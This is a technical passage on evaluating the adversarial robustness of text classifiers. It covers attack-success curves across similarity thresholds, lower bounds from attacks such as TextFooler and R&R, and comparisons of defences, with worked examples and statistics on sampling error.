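Image researchers draw such curves with the pixel budget $\varepsilon$ on the horizontal axis. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used them to compare 16 image classifiers under 15 attacks, because they thought that accuracy at one or two chosen budgets gave an incomplete picture. (They also plotted accuracy against iterations or queries and called that quantity "attack strength", though here it counts as search effort.)

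Testing at a single attack budget can lead studies to conflicting conclusions. One earlier study found that Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, an older design for image classifiers, while another found no such advantage. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to the different budgets the two studies used.

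The way to build the curve depends on the attack. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier $C$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x' :\, C(x') \ne y} \|x' - x\|_p$$

The researcher runs this attack once per image and records the distance it finds. The success rate at any $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so one set of runs yields the whole curve.

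A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change within a given budget $\varepsilon$. One run shows only whether the attack succeeds at that budget. To find the smallest sufficient budget for each image, the researcher can repeat the attack at every budget or do a binary search, which halves the range of possible budgets with each run. With 32 possible budgets, binary search takes five runs per image instead of up to 32.

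*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the curve partly to check the attack itself. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one permits, so a success rate that falls as the budget grows suggests a flaw in the attack. The paper also advises extending the curve to larger budgets until success reaches 100%, which should be possible because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class.

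Researchers still use this procedure for images. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, bases its whole evaluation on minimum-distance attacks and converts a well-known fixed-budget attack into one. The converted attack shrinks the budget towards the smallest distance found so far after each success, and enlarges it after each failure. One run can therefore approach the smallest successful change without a separate run for every budget.

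### The curve for text

For text, the smallest distance becomes the highest similarity. Let $x_i$ be a text that the classifier $F$ labels correctly as $y_i$, and let $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ be all the rewritings that satisfy the attack's other rules, such as its word threshold and its list of stop words. The highest similarity at which an adversarial example exists is

$$s_i^* = \max\{\mathrm{Sim}(x', x_i) : x' \in \mathcal{A}(x_i),\ F(x') \ne y_i\}$$

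If no rewriting in $\mathcal{A}(x_i)$ fools the classifier, set $s_i^* = -\infty$, so that the text never counts as a success. For $M$ correctly classified texts, the ideal curve is

$$S^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[s_i^* \ge \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, success at $\tau$ is the share of texts whose value is at least $\tau$.

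Lowering $\tau$ never removes a text from the count, so this curve can only rise or stay level. For example, a text with $s_i^* = 0.96$ counts at $\tau = 0.95$ and still counts at 0.90 and 0.80. The curve rises by $1/M$ each time $\tau$ passes one text's $s_i^*$ and is flat in between.

Unlike an image at distance zero from the original, a text with a similarity of exactly 1 can differ from the original, so the curve can start above zero. With USE, for example, success is above zero at $\tau = 1$ if a change of punctuation alone fools the classifier. At the other end, the curve may never reach 100%, however low the similarity threshold, because an attack that may only swap words for near-synonyms can't turn a review into an arbitrary text of the opposite class. The height at which the curve levels off depends on the attack's other rules as well as on the classifier.

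### Why an attack measures only a lower bound

Computing $s_i^*$ is infeasible for a text of ordinary length. If each word of a 20-word review can stay the same or change to one of 50 candidates, there are $51^{20}$ possible texts, or about $10^{34}$. TextFooler goes through the words once and tries each word's candidates, so it tries at most 1,000 texts.

Let $s_i$ be the similarity of the best adversarial example that an attack finds, or $-\infty$ if it finds none. A better one may exist, so $s_i \le s_i^*$, and the measured curve $S(\tau)$ lies on or below the ideal curve at every $\tau$. *Adversarial Frontiers* gives the equivalent inequality for distance. The distances an attack finds are never smaller than the true minimum, so measured robustness is never lower than true robustness. If an attack succeeds on 40% of texts at $\tau = 0.90$, the classifier fails on at least 40% of them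 at that threshold. Some of the other 60% may also have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

For this to hold, $s_i$ has to be the similarity between the finished text and the original. TextFooler's internal threshold can't be used instead, because the program compares each candidate with the previous version. Plotting success against that threshold would show little about how far the finished texts have moved from the originals.

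Combining several attacks gives a tighter bound than using one. For each text, the researcher takes the highest similarity at which any attack succeeded and builds the curve from those values. *Adversarial Frontiers* does this with distances and calls the result the attack frontier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends taking the worst case for each example, which is a stricter test than picking the attack with the best average.

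For text, the gain from combining attacks can be large. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* ran TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and an improved genetic attack on film-review phrases from SST-2, against four classifiers. The attacks fooled BERT on 80.7%, 63.9%, 78.2% and 80.6% of the texts, respectively, and at least one of them succeeded on 96.1%. The other three attacks thus added 15.4 percentage points to TextFooler's rate by succeeding on texts where it failed. On the other three classifiers, the combined rate was between 97.3% and 98.1%.

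Better searching explains only part of this. Each attack ran with its own default limits, so BAE could use words that TextFooler's rules forbid, and PWWS had no sentence threshold. Combining the attacks enlarged $\mathcal{A}$ as well as the search. To isolate the effect of the search, one would have to run all four attacks under the same rules and score every result with the same encoder.

### An example with ten texts

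Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, each label ten texts correctly, and that we somehow know the true values $s_i^*$:

- **Classifier A:** 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, and four texts that never fall.
- **Classifier B:** 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.86, and two texts that never fall.

To find the success rate at a threshold, count the values at or above it.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Successes against A | Successes against B |
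|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.80 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Almost any rewording makes A misclassify three of the texts, but attacks on the others all fail until the similarity threshold drops to 0.88. B withstands very small changes, but the number of successful attacks on it rises quickly between 0.96 and 0.90. The curves meet at 0.94, where attacks have succeeded on three texts for each classifier, and B's curve is higher at every threshold from 0.93 down. A study that tested only at 0.95 would therefore find B harder to attack, while one that tested only at 0.90 would find A harder. Each result would be correct for its own threshold, so the choice between the classifiers depends on which attack strengths matter.

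*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests reporting the median distance for attacks without a budget. The equivalent here is the similarity threshold at which attacks succeed on half the texts, which is 0.84 for A and 0.92 for B. By that measure A is clearly sturdier, but this single number hides its three very fragile texts. A mean would not work, because attacks never succeed on some of the texts, which leaves no finite value to average for them.

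### Attackable and robust texts

The value $s_i^*$ describes one text, so it can also serve to sort texts by how easily they fall. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, introduced this idea for images and then extended it to text in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. They define the minimum perturbation of text $n$ for classifier $k$ as

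$$\hat\delta_n^{(k)} = \min_{x \in \mathcal{A},\ F_k(x) \ne F_k(x_n)} \mathcal{G}(x_n, x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a distance between embeddings, such as 1 minus their cosine. For a correctly classified text and that choice of $\mathcal{G}$, the minimum perturbation is simply $1 - s_n^*$.

A text is attackable if its minimum perturbation is below a strict limit $\varepsilon_a$, and robust if it is above a more generous limit $\varepsilon_r$. Texts in between are in neither group. This gap makes sense because the exact distance at which people stop accepting a rewriting is uncertain, and a single cut-off would put texts with nearly equal minimum perturbations into opposite groups.

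Raina and Gales chose limits of 0.15 and 0.35 for TextFooler after plotting the share of SST-2 texts successfully attacked at each limit. If these are treated as cosine distances in the ten-text example, they correspond to similarities of 0.85 and 0.65. Classifier A then has four attackable texts, four robust ones and two in between, while B has eight attackable, two robust and none in between.

The cut-offs depend on the attack. TextFooler limits both word and sentence similarity, and the paper's measure of its perturbations includes both. BAE limits only sentence similarity, and its measured perturbations are much smaller as a result, so Raina and Gales lowered $\varepsilon_a$ to 0.03 to get a comparable number of attackable texts. They kept $\varepsilon_r$ at 0.35. A text that is attackable under TextFooler may therefore not be attackable under BAE, regardless of how the two attacks search.

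Which texts are easy to attack depends heavily on the attack. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by minimum perturbation under TextFooler and again under BAE, the rank correlation was between 0.03 and 0.17 across two datasets and three classifiers, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They had found an extremely high correlation between attacks on images, which changed pixels under the same norm. They attribute the disagreement for text to TextFooler and BAE drawing their replacement words from different sources. A curve for text thus describes a classifier together with a particular set of permitted rewritings.

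This disagreement also undermined an attempt to avoid running the attack. Finding a minimum perturbation for every text is slow, so Raina and Gales trained a small network to predict which texts would be attackable on every classifier in a group, including one not seen in training. With TextFooler's perturbations on SST-2, the network had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the unseen classifier's own confidence. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. With BAE's perturbations, the network did no better than the confidence score, with both at 0.555.

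### Filtering one run or rerunning at each threshold

A researcher with an ordinary attack program can build the curve by filtering or by rerunning. In filtering, the researcher runs the attack once with a loose similarity limit, scores the finished texts for similarity to the originals, and then, for each point on the curve, discards those that score below $\tau$. Rerunning means attacking all the texts again for each $\tau$, with the program's own limit set to that value.

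Filtering copies the image procedure of sorting distances, and it takes much less computation. But sorting works for images because a minimum-distance attack searches for the closest adversarial example. Most text attacks stop at the first example that succeeds, even if one much more similar to the original text is available.

As with BERT-Attack's check after the search, filtering can then miss an allowed attack. Take a made-up review that the classifier is 90% confident is positive, where the label changes once the confidence falls below 50%. The attack starts with the most important word, which has two possible replacements:

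- A harsh replacement lowers the confidence to 40% and the similarity to 0.86.
- A mild replacement lowers the confidence to 60% and the similarity to 0.97.

Replacing the next word as well would lower the confidence by another 20 points and the similarity by another 0.03.

With a similarity limit of 0.80, the program makes the harsh replacement and stops with a text at 0.86, which filtering at 0.90 discards. If the researcher reruns the attack with a limit of 0.90, the program makes the mild replacement instead, moves on to the next word, and reaches a confidence of 40% at a similarity of 0.94. Filtering the first run therefore records a failure at every threshold above 0.86, although the attack can succeed at thresholds up to 0.94.

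The filtered curve is still a valid lower bound, but it can be well below the true curve. The error is likely to be largest at strict thresholds, because a loose limit lets an attack stop at a text far from the original. Stopping at the first success causes no error when that success is also the most similar one, so the size of the error varies between attacks and between classifiers. Filtering can therefore make one attack look weaker than another even if they differ mainly in when they stop.

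A less obvious fault of rerunning is that loosening the limit can turn a success into a failure. In a variant of the example, the harsh replacement lowers the confidence only to 55%. With a limit of 0.85, the program still chooses it, since the mild one leaves the confidence at 60%. The similarity is now 0.86, and replacing the next word would take it to 0.83, below the limit. If no other word helps, the attack fails. A limit of 0.90 rules out the harsh replacement, so the program chooses the mild one and succeeds at 0.94, as before.

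By the standard of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a curve that falls as the attacker gets more freedom points to a flawed attack. Here the flaw is the program's habit of taking the most damaging swap at each step. It also upsets binary search, which assumes that an attack that works at one limit will work at every looser one. The remedy is easy, because the text found at 0.94 remains an allowed attack at 0.85. Combining the runs gives a curve that can't fall:

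1. Run the attack at the loosest threshold, and score each success against the original.
2. For each text that fell, set the limit just above the score found and run the attack again. Repeat until it fails.
3. For each text that didn't fall, try a few stricter limits in case a harsh swap led the search into a dead end.
4. Keep the highest score for each text over all runs, and count the scores at or above each $\tau$.

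Step 2 is roughly the text equivalent of the shrinking budget used for images in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The resulting curve is still a lower bound, and it is never below the curve from filtering the initial run.

Rerunning the attack at each threshold takes more computing time, and how much more depends greatly on the attack. In tests by Xu and colleagues on short film reviews, TextFooler took an average of 0.45 seconds per text and their own attack, R&R, took 15.8. At those speeds, attacking 1,000 texts at ten thresholds would take about an hour and a quarter with TextFooler and 44 hours with R&R. Filtering results instead is therefore hard to justify for TextFooler, but easier to justify for slower attacks.

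Undoing unnecessary edits is another improvement, and it takes less computation. Once an attack has succeeded, the program restores the original words one at a time and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong. This normally raises the text's similarity to the original. R&R does this every ten steps of its search. When Xu and colleagues compared versions of R&R over a range of similarity thresholds, it performed worst without restoration, better with restoration once at the end, and best with periodic restoration, since the attack could then use the regained similarity to try other edits.

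### R&R's curves

In the R&R study, Xu and colleagues published curves of this kind for text, plotting attack success against the minimum USE cosine for R&R, TextFooler and CLARE on five datasets and three kinds of classifier. They report that R&R's curve was above the other two at most thresholds. They also give the success rates at a threshold of 0.95, which were as follows for BERT.

| Dataset | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
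|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 16.8% | 28.8% | 54.1% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Question types | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% |
| Fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% |

On AG News, a researcher who used only TextFooler would have estimated BERT's failure rate at 16.8%, but BERT fails on at least 54.1% of texts at the same threshold. The difference comes only from the choice of attack. R&R also had the highest success rate of the three attacks against the other two classifiers, although on fake news it led CLARE by only 76.4% to 76.0% against FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors.

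The low success rates on question types probably have more to do with length than with robustness. These questions average eight words, and the same $\tau$ is stricter on short texts, so curves from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

R&R has an advantage that TextFooler lacks, because it optimises the score that Xu's group then use to judge it. At each step it proposes a rewriting $u$ of the original $x$ and computes a "critique score" made up of three penalties. The penalty for similarity is

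$$20 \times \min(\cos(H(u), H(x)) - 0.95,\ 0)$$

where $H$ is USE. The other two penalise text that a language model finds less predictable than the original, and text that the classifier still gets right. R&R always accepts a rewriting that raises the total, and accepts one that lowers it by $d$ with probability $e^{-d}$. A rewriting that takes the similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 and changes nothing else lowers the score by 1, so R&R accepts it 37% of the time. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 has only a 5% chance, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 costs nothing.

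R&R therefore aims for a USE similarity of 0.95, the same threshold used in the table. TextFooler's check allows the text to drift much further, and its search doesn't aim for 0.95 over the whole text. R&R also searches much more, with up to 200 steps on 50 copies of each text. But extra time can't explain its lead over CLARE, since R&R took 15.8 seconds per text and CLARE took 14.4.

The way the curve was built may have widened the gap further. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they reran the attacks at each threshold or filtered one set of results. Filtering would hurt TextFooler more than R&R, because TextFooler stops at its first success, while R&R continues until half of its copies fool the classifier and then returns the one with the best critique score. The paper concludes that for some texts R&R can find an example above 0.95 and the other attacks can't. If the results were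 filtered, they show only that the other attacks didn't find one.

Whether it is fair to optimise the score depends on what the curve is for. The ideal curve is based on the highest USE similarity at which an adversarial example exists, so an attack that maximises USE similarity directly is the right tool for estimating it. The result is weaker evidence that the classifier errs on texts with the same meaning, because such an attack will also find texts whose similarity USE overestimates. In one of R&R's printed examples, changing "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list" makes BERT label a negative film review positive, which is plainly an error. In another, changing "private lab" to "bio testing company" in a news item moves BERT's label from technology to business, which some readers might think is correct. Human raters generally preferred R&R's examples, so its lead comes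 not only from exploiting USE, but scoring the finished texts with a second encoder that the attack never used would be a useful check.

### Choices that change the plot

The same attack results can produce quite different plots, and the easiest difference to overlook is the direction of the horizontal axis. Image researchers put larger budgets on the right, so success rises from left to right. If $\tau$ increases to the right, success falls instead, because the strongest attacks are on the left. Plotting $1 - \tau$ or reversing the axis restores the usual rising curve. Plotting after-attack accuracy instead of success also flips the curve, because accuracy falls as success rises.

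The scale of the score also affects the shape of the curve. Compared with a cosine axis, an angular one stretches the strict end of the curve and squeezes the loose end, so the same success rates can seem to rise steeply on one plot and gradually on the other.

The height of the curve depends on the denominator. Suppose that B's ten texts come from a test set of twelve, and that B misclassifies the other two before any attack. At $\tau = 0.90$, the attack success rate is 7/10, or 70%. Counting the two initial errors as failures that need no change to the text gives a failure rate of 9/12, or 75%, and a curve that starts at 17%. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts initial errors this way in its accuracy curves.

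*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* also divides by all texts, but counts any change in the prediction as a success. With only two labels, changing a wrong prediction makes it right, so this method can count a corrected mistake as a successful attack. On SST-2, where BERT was 91.8% accurate, about 8% of the texts could be affected. Excluding texts that the classifier initially got wrong and reporting its starting accuracy separately avoids this problem.

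The range of thresholds plotted can change which classifier looks more fragile. In the ten-text example, A looks more fragile throughout a plot from 0.95 to 1, but B looks more fragile in a plot from 0.80 to 0.90. A wide range is safer, and it should include thresholds loose enough for the curve to level off. If the curve levels off below 100%, the researcher can test the attack by removing its other limits. Success should then approach 100% unless the classifier gives every text the same label. If it still falls short, the attack is probably not searching properly.

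If thresholds are widely spaced, two curves can appear to cross in the wrong place. At thresholds of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, A loses 1, 3 and 6 texts and B loses 0, 7 and 8. Straight lines between only those points cross at about 0.97, although the real curves meet at 0.94. A researcher who has recorded a score for every text doesn't need a grid and can draw each step where it occurs. If a grid is unavoidable, it helps to put the points where the curve is changing. *Adversarial Frontiers* did this for AutoAttack, a standard set of fixed-budget image attacks, by running it at the usual benchmark budget and at nine percentiles of the distances that other attacks had found.

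With fewer texts, more of the detail in the curve is sampling noise. Near a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 texts and 1.6 with 1,000. Every point comes from the same texts, so an unlucky sample can shift a long stretch of the curve in one direction, and even a smooth curve can be imprecise.

The height of a similarity curve also depends on the attack's other limits, which stay fixed along the curve. Xu and colleagues set no limit on fluency when they varied the similarity threshold. They drew separate curves for fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to a language model, with the similarity threshold fixed at 0.95. Adding a fluency limit to the similarity curves could have lowered the ideal curve but not raised it, because such a limit can only remove rewritings from $\mathcal{A}$.

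## Comparing defences by their curves

A defence is a change to a classifier, its training or its input texts that is meant to make attacks fail more often. To measure how much it helps, a researcher can plot attack success against the similarity threshold $\tau$ for the classifier with and without the defence, using the same attack, texts and sentence encoder. At any given threshold, the classifier with the lower curve resists the attack better.

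### What to read from two curves

The simplest comparison uses the height of each curve at a chosen threshold. Suppose that at $\tau = 0.95$ the attack succeeds on 40% of texts without the defence and 20% with it. The gap of 20 percentage points means that the defence saves 200 of every 1,000 texts attacked, and the ratio of 2 means that it stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A defence that lowers success from 2% to 1% has the same ratio but saves only 10 texts in 1,000.

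Both curves usually approach zero at the strict end, so the gap between them shrinks there even if the defence works as well as before. The gap can also close at the loose end, because an attacker with enough freedom fools nearly any classifier.

Another useful comparison is where each curve begins to rise as the threshold falls from 1. An early rise means some texts fail after almost any rewording. A defence may delay the rise by protecting these fragile texts, or it may leave them exposed and only slow the rise afterwards.

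Readers can also compare the curves at a fixed success rate. If the attack reaches 30% success at a similarity of 0.95 without the defence and only at 0.88 with it, the attacker has to move the text further from the original in embedding space to get the same result.

### When the curves cross

If two curves cross, neither classifier is more robust overall, as with classifiers A and B in the ten-text example. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert found such crossings among published defences for image classifiers in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). For three of the four defences they tested, the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier got wrong under attack, including those it got wrong before the attack.

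| Largest change to a pixel | No defence | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Margin training for two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, was the best of the four defences at the smallest budget and the worst at the largest, though only by a point. All three budgets are within the range image researchers normally use, so a paper's conclusion could depend on which one it picked.

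Testing at a few more thresholds doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse's group prove that for any two separate sets of thresholds, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better at every threshold in the first set and the other is better at every threshold in the second. Tests can therefore miss a reversal between the chosen thresholds. The group also checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single threshold, and only five covered the range extensively.

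Whole curves can also reveal a defence that fits one threshold too closely. On two image datasets, Risse's group saw the curve of a defended classifier change slope near the budget used in its training. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, because training can move the decision boundary just past the tested distance without adding much robustness beyond it. A text defence tuned to $\tau = 0.95$ could have the same fault and still look excellent when measured only at 0.95.

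Converting the scores from cosine to angular similarity only moves a crossing to the equivalent threshold, but changing the encoder can remove it. Risse and colleagues show that even for linear classifiers, two curves may cross under one pixel norm and not under another. Sentence encoders also differ in which of two rewritings they score as closer to the original, so a crossing found with USE may not appear with a different encoder.

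### The area between two curves

Some researchers reduce a curve to a single number by measuring the area under it. Dividing by the width of the range gives the average success rate:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{\tau_{hi} - \tau_{lo}} \int_{\tau_{lo}}^{\tau_{hi}} S(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The area between two curves, divided by the width of the range, is the difference between their averages. If the curves cross, the parts where each is lower partly cancel out. Two papers use an equivalent average for accuracy under numerical changes to the input. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) averages accuracy from zero to a maximum budget and calls the result the Robustness Index. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) averages it between a minimum and a maximum. In both cases, someone has to choose the range.

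The choice of similarity threshold can change which classifier appears more robust. In a made-up example, attacks on classifier P succeed on 10% of texts at thresholds above 0.90 and on 60% at lower thresholds, while attacks on classifier Q succeed on 30% at every threshold. P therefore appears more robust than Q only at thresholds above 0.90.

| Range and scale | Average for P | Average for Q | More robust by this measure |
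|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine from 0.90 to 1 | 10% | 30% | P |
| Cosine from 0.80 to 1 | 35% | 30% | Q |
| The same range, measured in degrees | 25% | 30% | P |

Lowering the bottom of the similarity range from 0.90 to 0.80 reverses the ranking. Measuring the same range in degrees instead of cosine reverses it again, although the attack results are the same. Cosines from 0.90 to 1 make up half of the range from 0.80 to 1, but they cover 25.8 of its 36.9 degrees, so P's good results there count for more.

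Each encoder stretches and compresses different parts of the similarity axis, so areas calculated with different encoders aren't comparable.

If one defence's curve is lower over the whole range, the area under it is smaller on every scale, but the ranking is already visible from the curves. If the curves cross, comparing areas weights each range of thresholds by its width on the chosen scale, which is unrelated to how much those thresholds matter in use.

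### Two text defences at five settings

Hauser's group also tested two defences for BERT classifiers in 2021. One, data augmentation, adds altered texts to each batch during training. To make them, the program replaces the most important 40% of the words in each text with neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. It finds the important words using gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the training error. It picks less similar neighbours more often because attacks tend to use those too. Training the news classifier this way took about five and a half hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training.

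The other defence, post-processing, runs when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each with neighbours, and adds up the classifier's scores for the copies. It then picks the label with the highest total. Both defences leave stop words unchanged.

Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifiers with TextFooler, corrected so that it always compares the altered text with the original. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after ordinary training ("normal"), augmentation ("aug.") and augmentation followed by post-processing ("both"). Each limit is a minimum cosine similarity.

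| Word limit | Sentence limit | News: normal | News: aug. | News: both | Yelp: normal | Yelp: aug. | Yelp: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 88.79 | 55.58 | 4.49 | 91.40 | 38.46 | 5.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.878 | 24.95 | 16.11 | 3.31 | 49.22 | 13.74 | 3.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 22.52 | 10.79 | 2.07 | 42.59 | 10.34 | 2.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 11.63 | 7.12 | 1.91 | 25.18 | 7.78 | 2.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.51 | 4.50 | 0.99 | 11.09 | 2.87 | 0.71 |

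On news, augmentation lowers success by 33.2 points at the loosest setting and by 3.0 points at the strictest, but it stops a similar share of the successful attacks at both. Success without augmentation is 1.6 times success with it at the loosest setting and 1.7 times at the strictest, which means that augmentation stops a little under two fifths and two fifths of the successful attacks, respectively. The gap alone therefore understates how much augmentation helps against careful attacks. The ratio is similar at the other settings except the third, where it is 2.1.

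Augmentation helps more on Yelp by either measure. The ratio there is 2.4 at the loosest setting and between 3.2 and 4.1 at the others. The three classifiers are in the same order in every row on both datasets, so there is no evidence at the tested settings that their curves cross.

Joining the values in each column into a curve would be a mistake, partly because the settings vary two limits at once. The second and third rows aren't in order of strictness. Going from the second to the third tightens the word limit from 0.50 to 0.70 but loosens the sentence limit from 0.878 to 0.85, so each setting permits some rewritings that the other forbids. The sentence limit changes alone only between the first two rows and between the third and fourth. Between the third and fourth, tightening it from 0.85 to 0.90 cuts the attack success rate on news from 22.5% to 11.6% for normal training and from 10.8%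 to 7.1% with augmentation.

The augmented classifier may also change from row to row. Hauser's group used the same word limit for augmentation as for the attack, which implies up to three augmented models per dataset, for limits of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. Each augmentation column would then show results for a training method that adapts to the attacker, whereas a deployed classifier has to face every attacker with the same training. A model augmented only with words with similarity above 0.80 would probably do worse against an attack that may use words down to 0.50. A proper curve would require attacking a single augmented model at all the settings.

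The post-processing figures have a different problem, which is that TextFooler attacked the augmented classifier without post-processing. Post-processing was then applied to the adversarial examples it had found and corrected most of them, about 92% on news at the loosest setting and 78% at the strictest. Hauser and colleagues expect that attacking the whole system would remain difficult, but they leave the question open. The "both" columns therefore show only how many of these existing examples survive post-processing, and a direct attack might find others.

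### Results at a single threshold

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the R&R attack, also tested two defences, both with a minimum USE cosine of 0.95. One removes words to which a language model assigns a low probability in context. The other, SHIELD, changes the classifier's last layer. The table compares attack success rates against these defences with those against the undefended BERT classifier.

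| Attack | News: none | News: filter | News: SHIELD | Fake news: none | Fake news: filter | Fake news: SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.8% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 29.9% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| CLARE | 28.8% | 5.6% | 18.2% | 48.9% | 19.0% | 51.1% |
| R&R | 54.1% | 22.3% | 30.6% | 57.0% | 23.1% | 59.4% |

The filter has the lower attack success rate in every row, but the two tests weren't equally hard. Xu's group attacked the SHIELD classifiers directly but tested the filter on examples found by attacking undefended classifiers. That difference may explain the filter's advantage, as it may for Hauser's post-processing.

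SHIELD's value on fake news depends on the attack. It reduced TextFooler's success rate by almost half, but didn't protect against CLARE or R&R. Their success rates were about two points higher with SHIELD, though the rise may be noise. The comparison doesn't show whether SHIELD helps at thresholds of 0.98 or 0.85, or how often the filter damages an ordinary text by removing a harmless word. Xu's group drew curves over a range of thresholds, but only to compare attacks.

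In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) benchmarked far more defences, eight in total, on six datasets. They attacked whole test sets because many earlier papers used only small samples. Their attacks were TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings. The table shows some of their results for BERT on the film-review dataset SST-2.

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After TextBugger |
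|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| TAVAT (adds harmful noise to word vectors in training) | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% |
| Flooding-X (stops the training error from falling too low) | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Adversarial label smoothing (discourages overconfident answers) | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% |
| TTSO++ (adjusts the confidence of answers in training) | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own variant of an earlier method, performs far better than the other defences. The order of the weaker defences depends on the attack. Flooding-X does slightly better than TAVAT against TextFooler but worse against TextBugger. The two attacks follow different rules, so their results aren't two points on one curve.

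The benchmark also covers only loose similarity thresholds. Tests by Hauser's group showed that TextFooler's default settings hardly limit how far the text drifts. The published results don't show whether TTSO++ would keep its lead at a strict threshold measured against the original text, or whether the curves would converge or cross.

Hauser's group compared augmentation with adversarial training at a single setting, TextFooler's original one, and the better defence depended on the dataset. On news, attacks succeeded on 52.4% of texts with augmentation and 34.5% with adversarial training. On Yelp the figures were 29.8% and 59.5%. Adversarial training took 160 hours on news and 108 on Yelp, where the group stopped it early to save computing time, so the Yelp result may understate how well adversarial training works.

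Work from 2025 and 2026 has occasionally varied the similarity threshold, but mostly to test attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has a language model score the similarity and tries different minimum scores. On two datasets, attacks with GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often with a minimum of 7 than with a minimum of 5. A higher minimum permits fewer texts, so the increase must come from the search or from chance. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lowers the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 in attacks that try to reduce the confidence a language model states in its answers. In most cases this made little difference.

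Fixed settings are still common. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) include a minimum similarity in their definition of an attack on a sentiment classifier, but they configure the competing attacks as in the original papers. Their defence looks for word swaps that often fool classifiers and reverses them. They report that it does better than all known defences against three of four attacks, but this doesn't show how its advantage depends on the similarity threshold. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for small query budgets, reports the USE similarity of the finished examples but doesn't test a range of limits on it.

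*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) plots attack success against similarity thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for 19 models that process images and text. The similarity score measures how closely a model's description of the altered image matches its description of the image the attacker wants it to see. A higher threshold requires the attack to deceive the model more completely but doesn't limit the change to the input, so these curves don't measure attack strength in the sense used here.

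### Sampling error and training runs

Part of any gap between two curves is chance. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ texts, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 texts in each of Hauser's test samples, a success rate of 7.51% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The next table applies this formula to the loosest and strictest settings on news. It treats all 1,000 texts as attacked; the true number is about 5% lower, which hardly changes the result.

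| Setting | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 33.2 points | 29.6 to 36.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Strictest | 3.0 points | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

The ratio is much less certain under the strictest limits because few attacks succeed there. The results are consistent with a constant ratio, but also with a defence that becomes somewhat weaker or considerably stronger as the limits tighten.

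These intervals are probably too wide, because both classifiers faced the same texts. A paired comparison takes advantage of that by counting the texts on which the outcomes differ. If the attack succeeds on $b$ texts only without the defence and on $c$ texts only with it, the gap is $(b - c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

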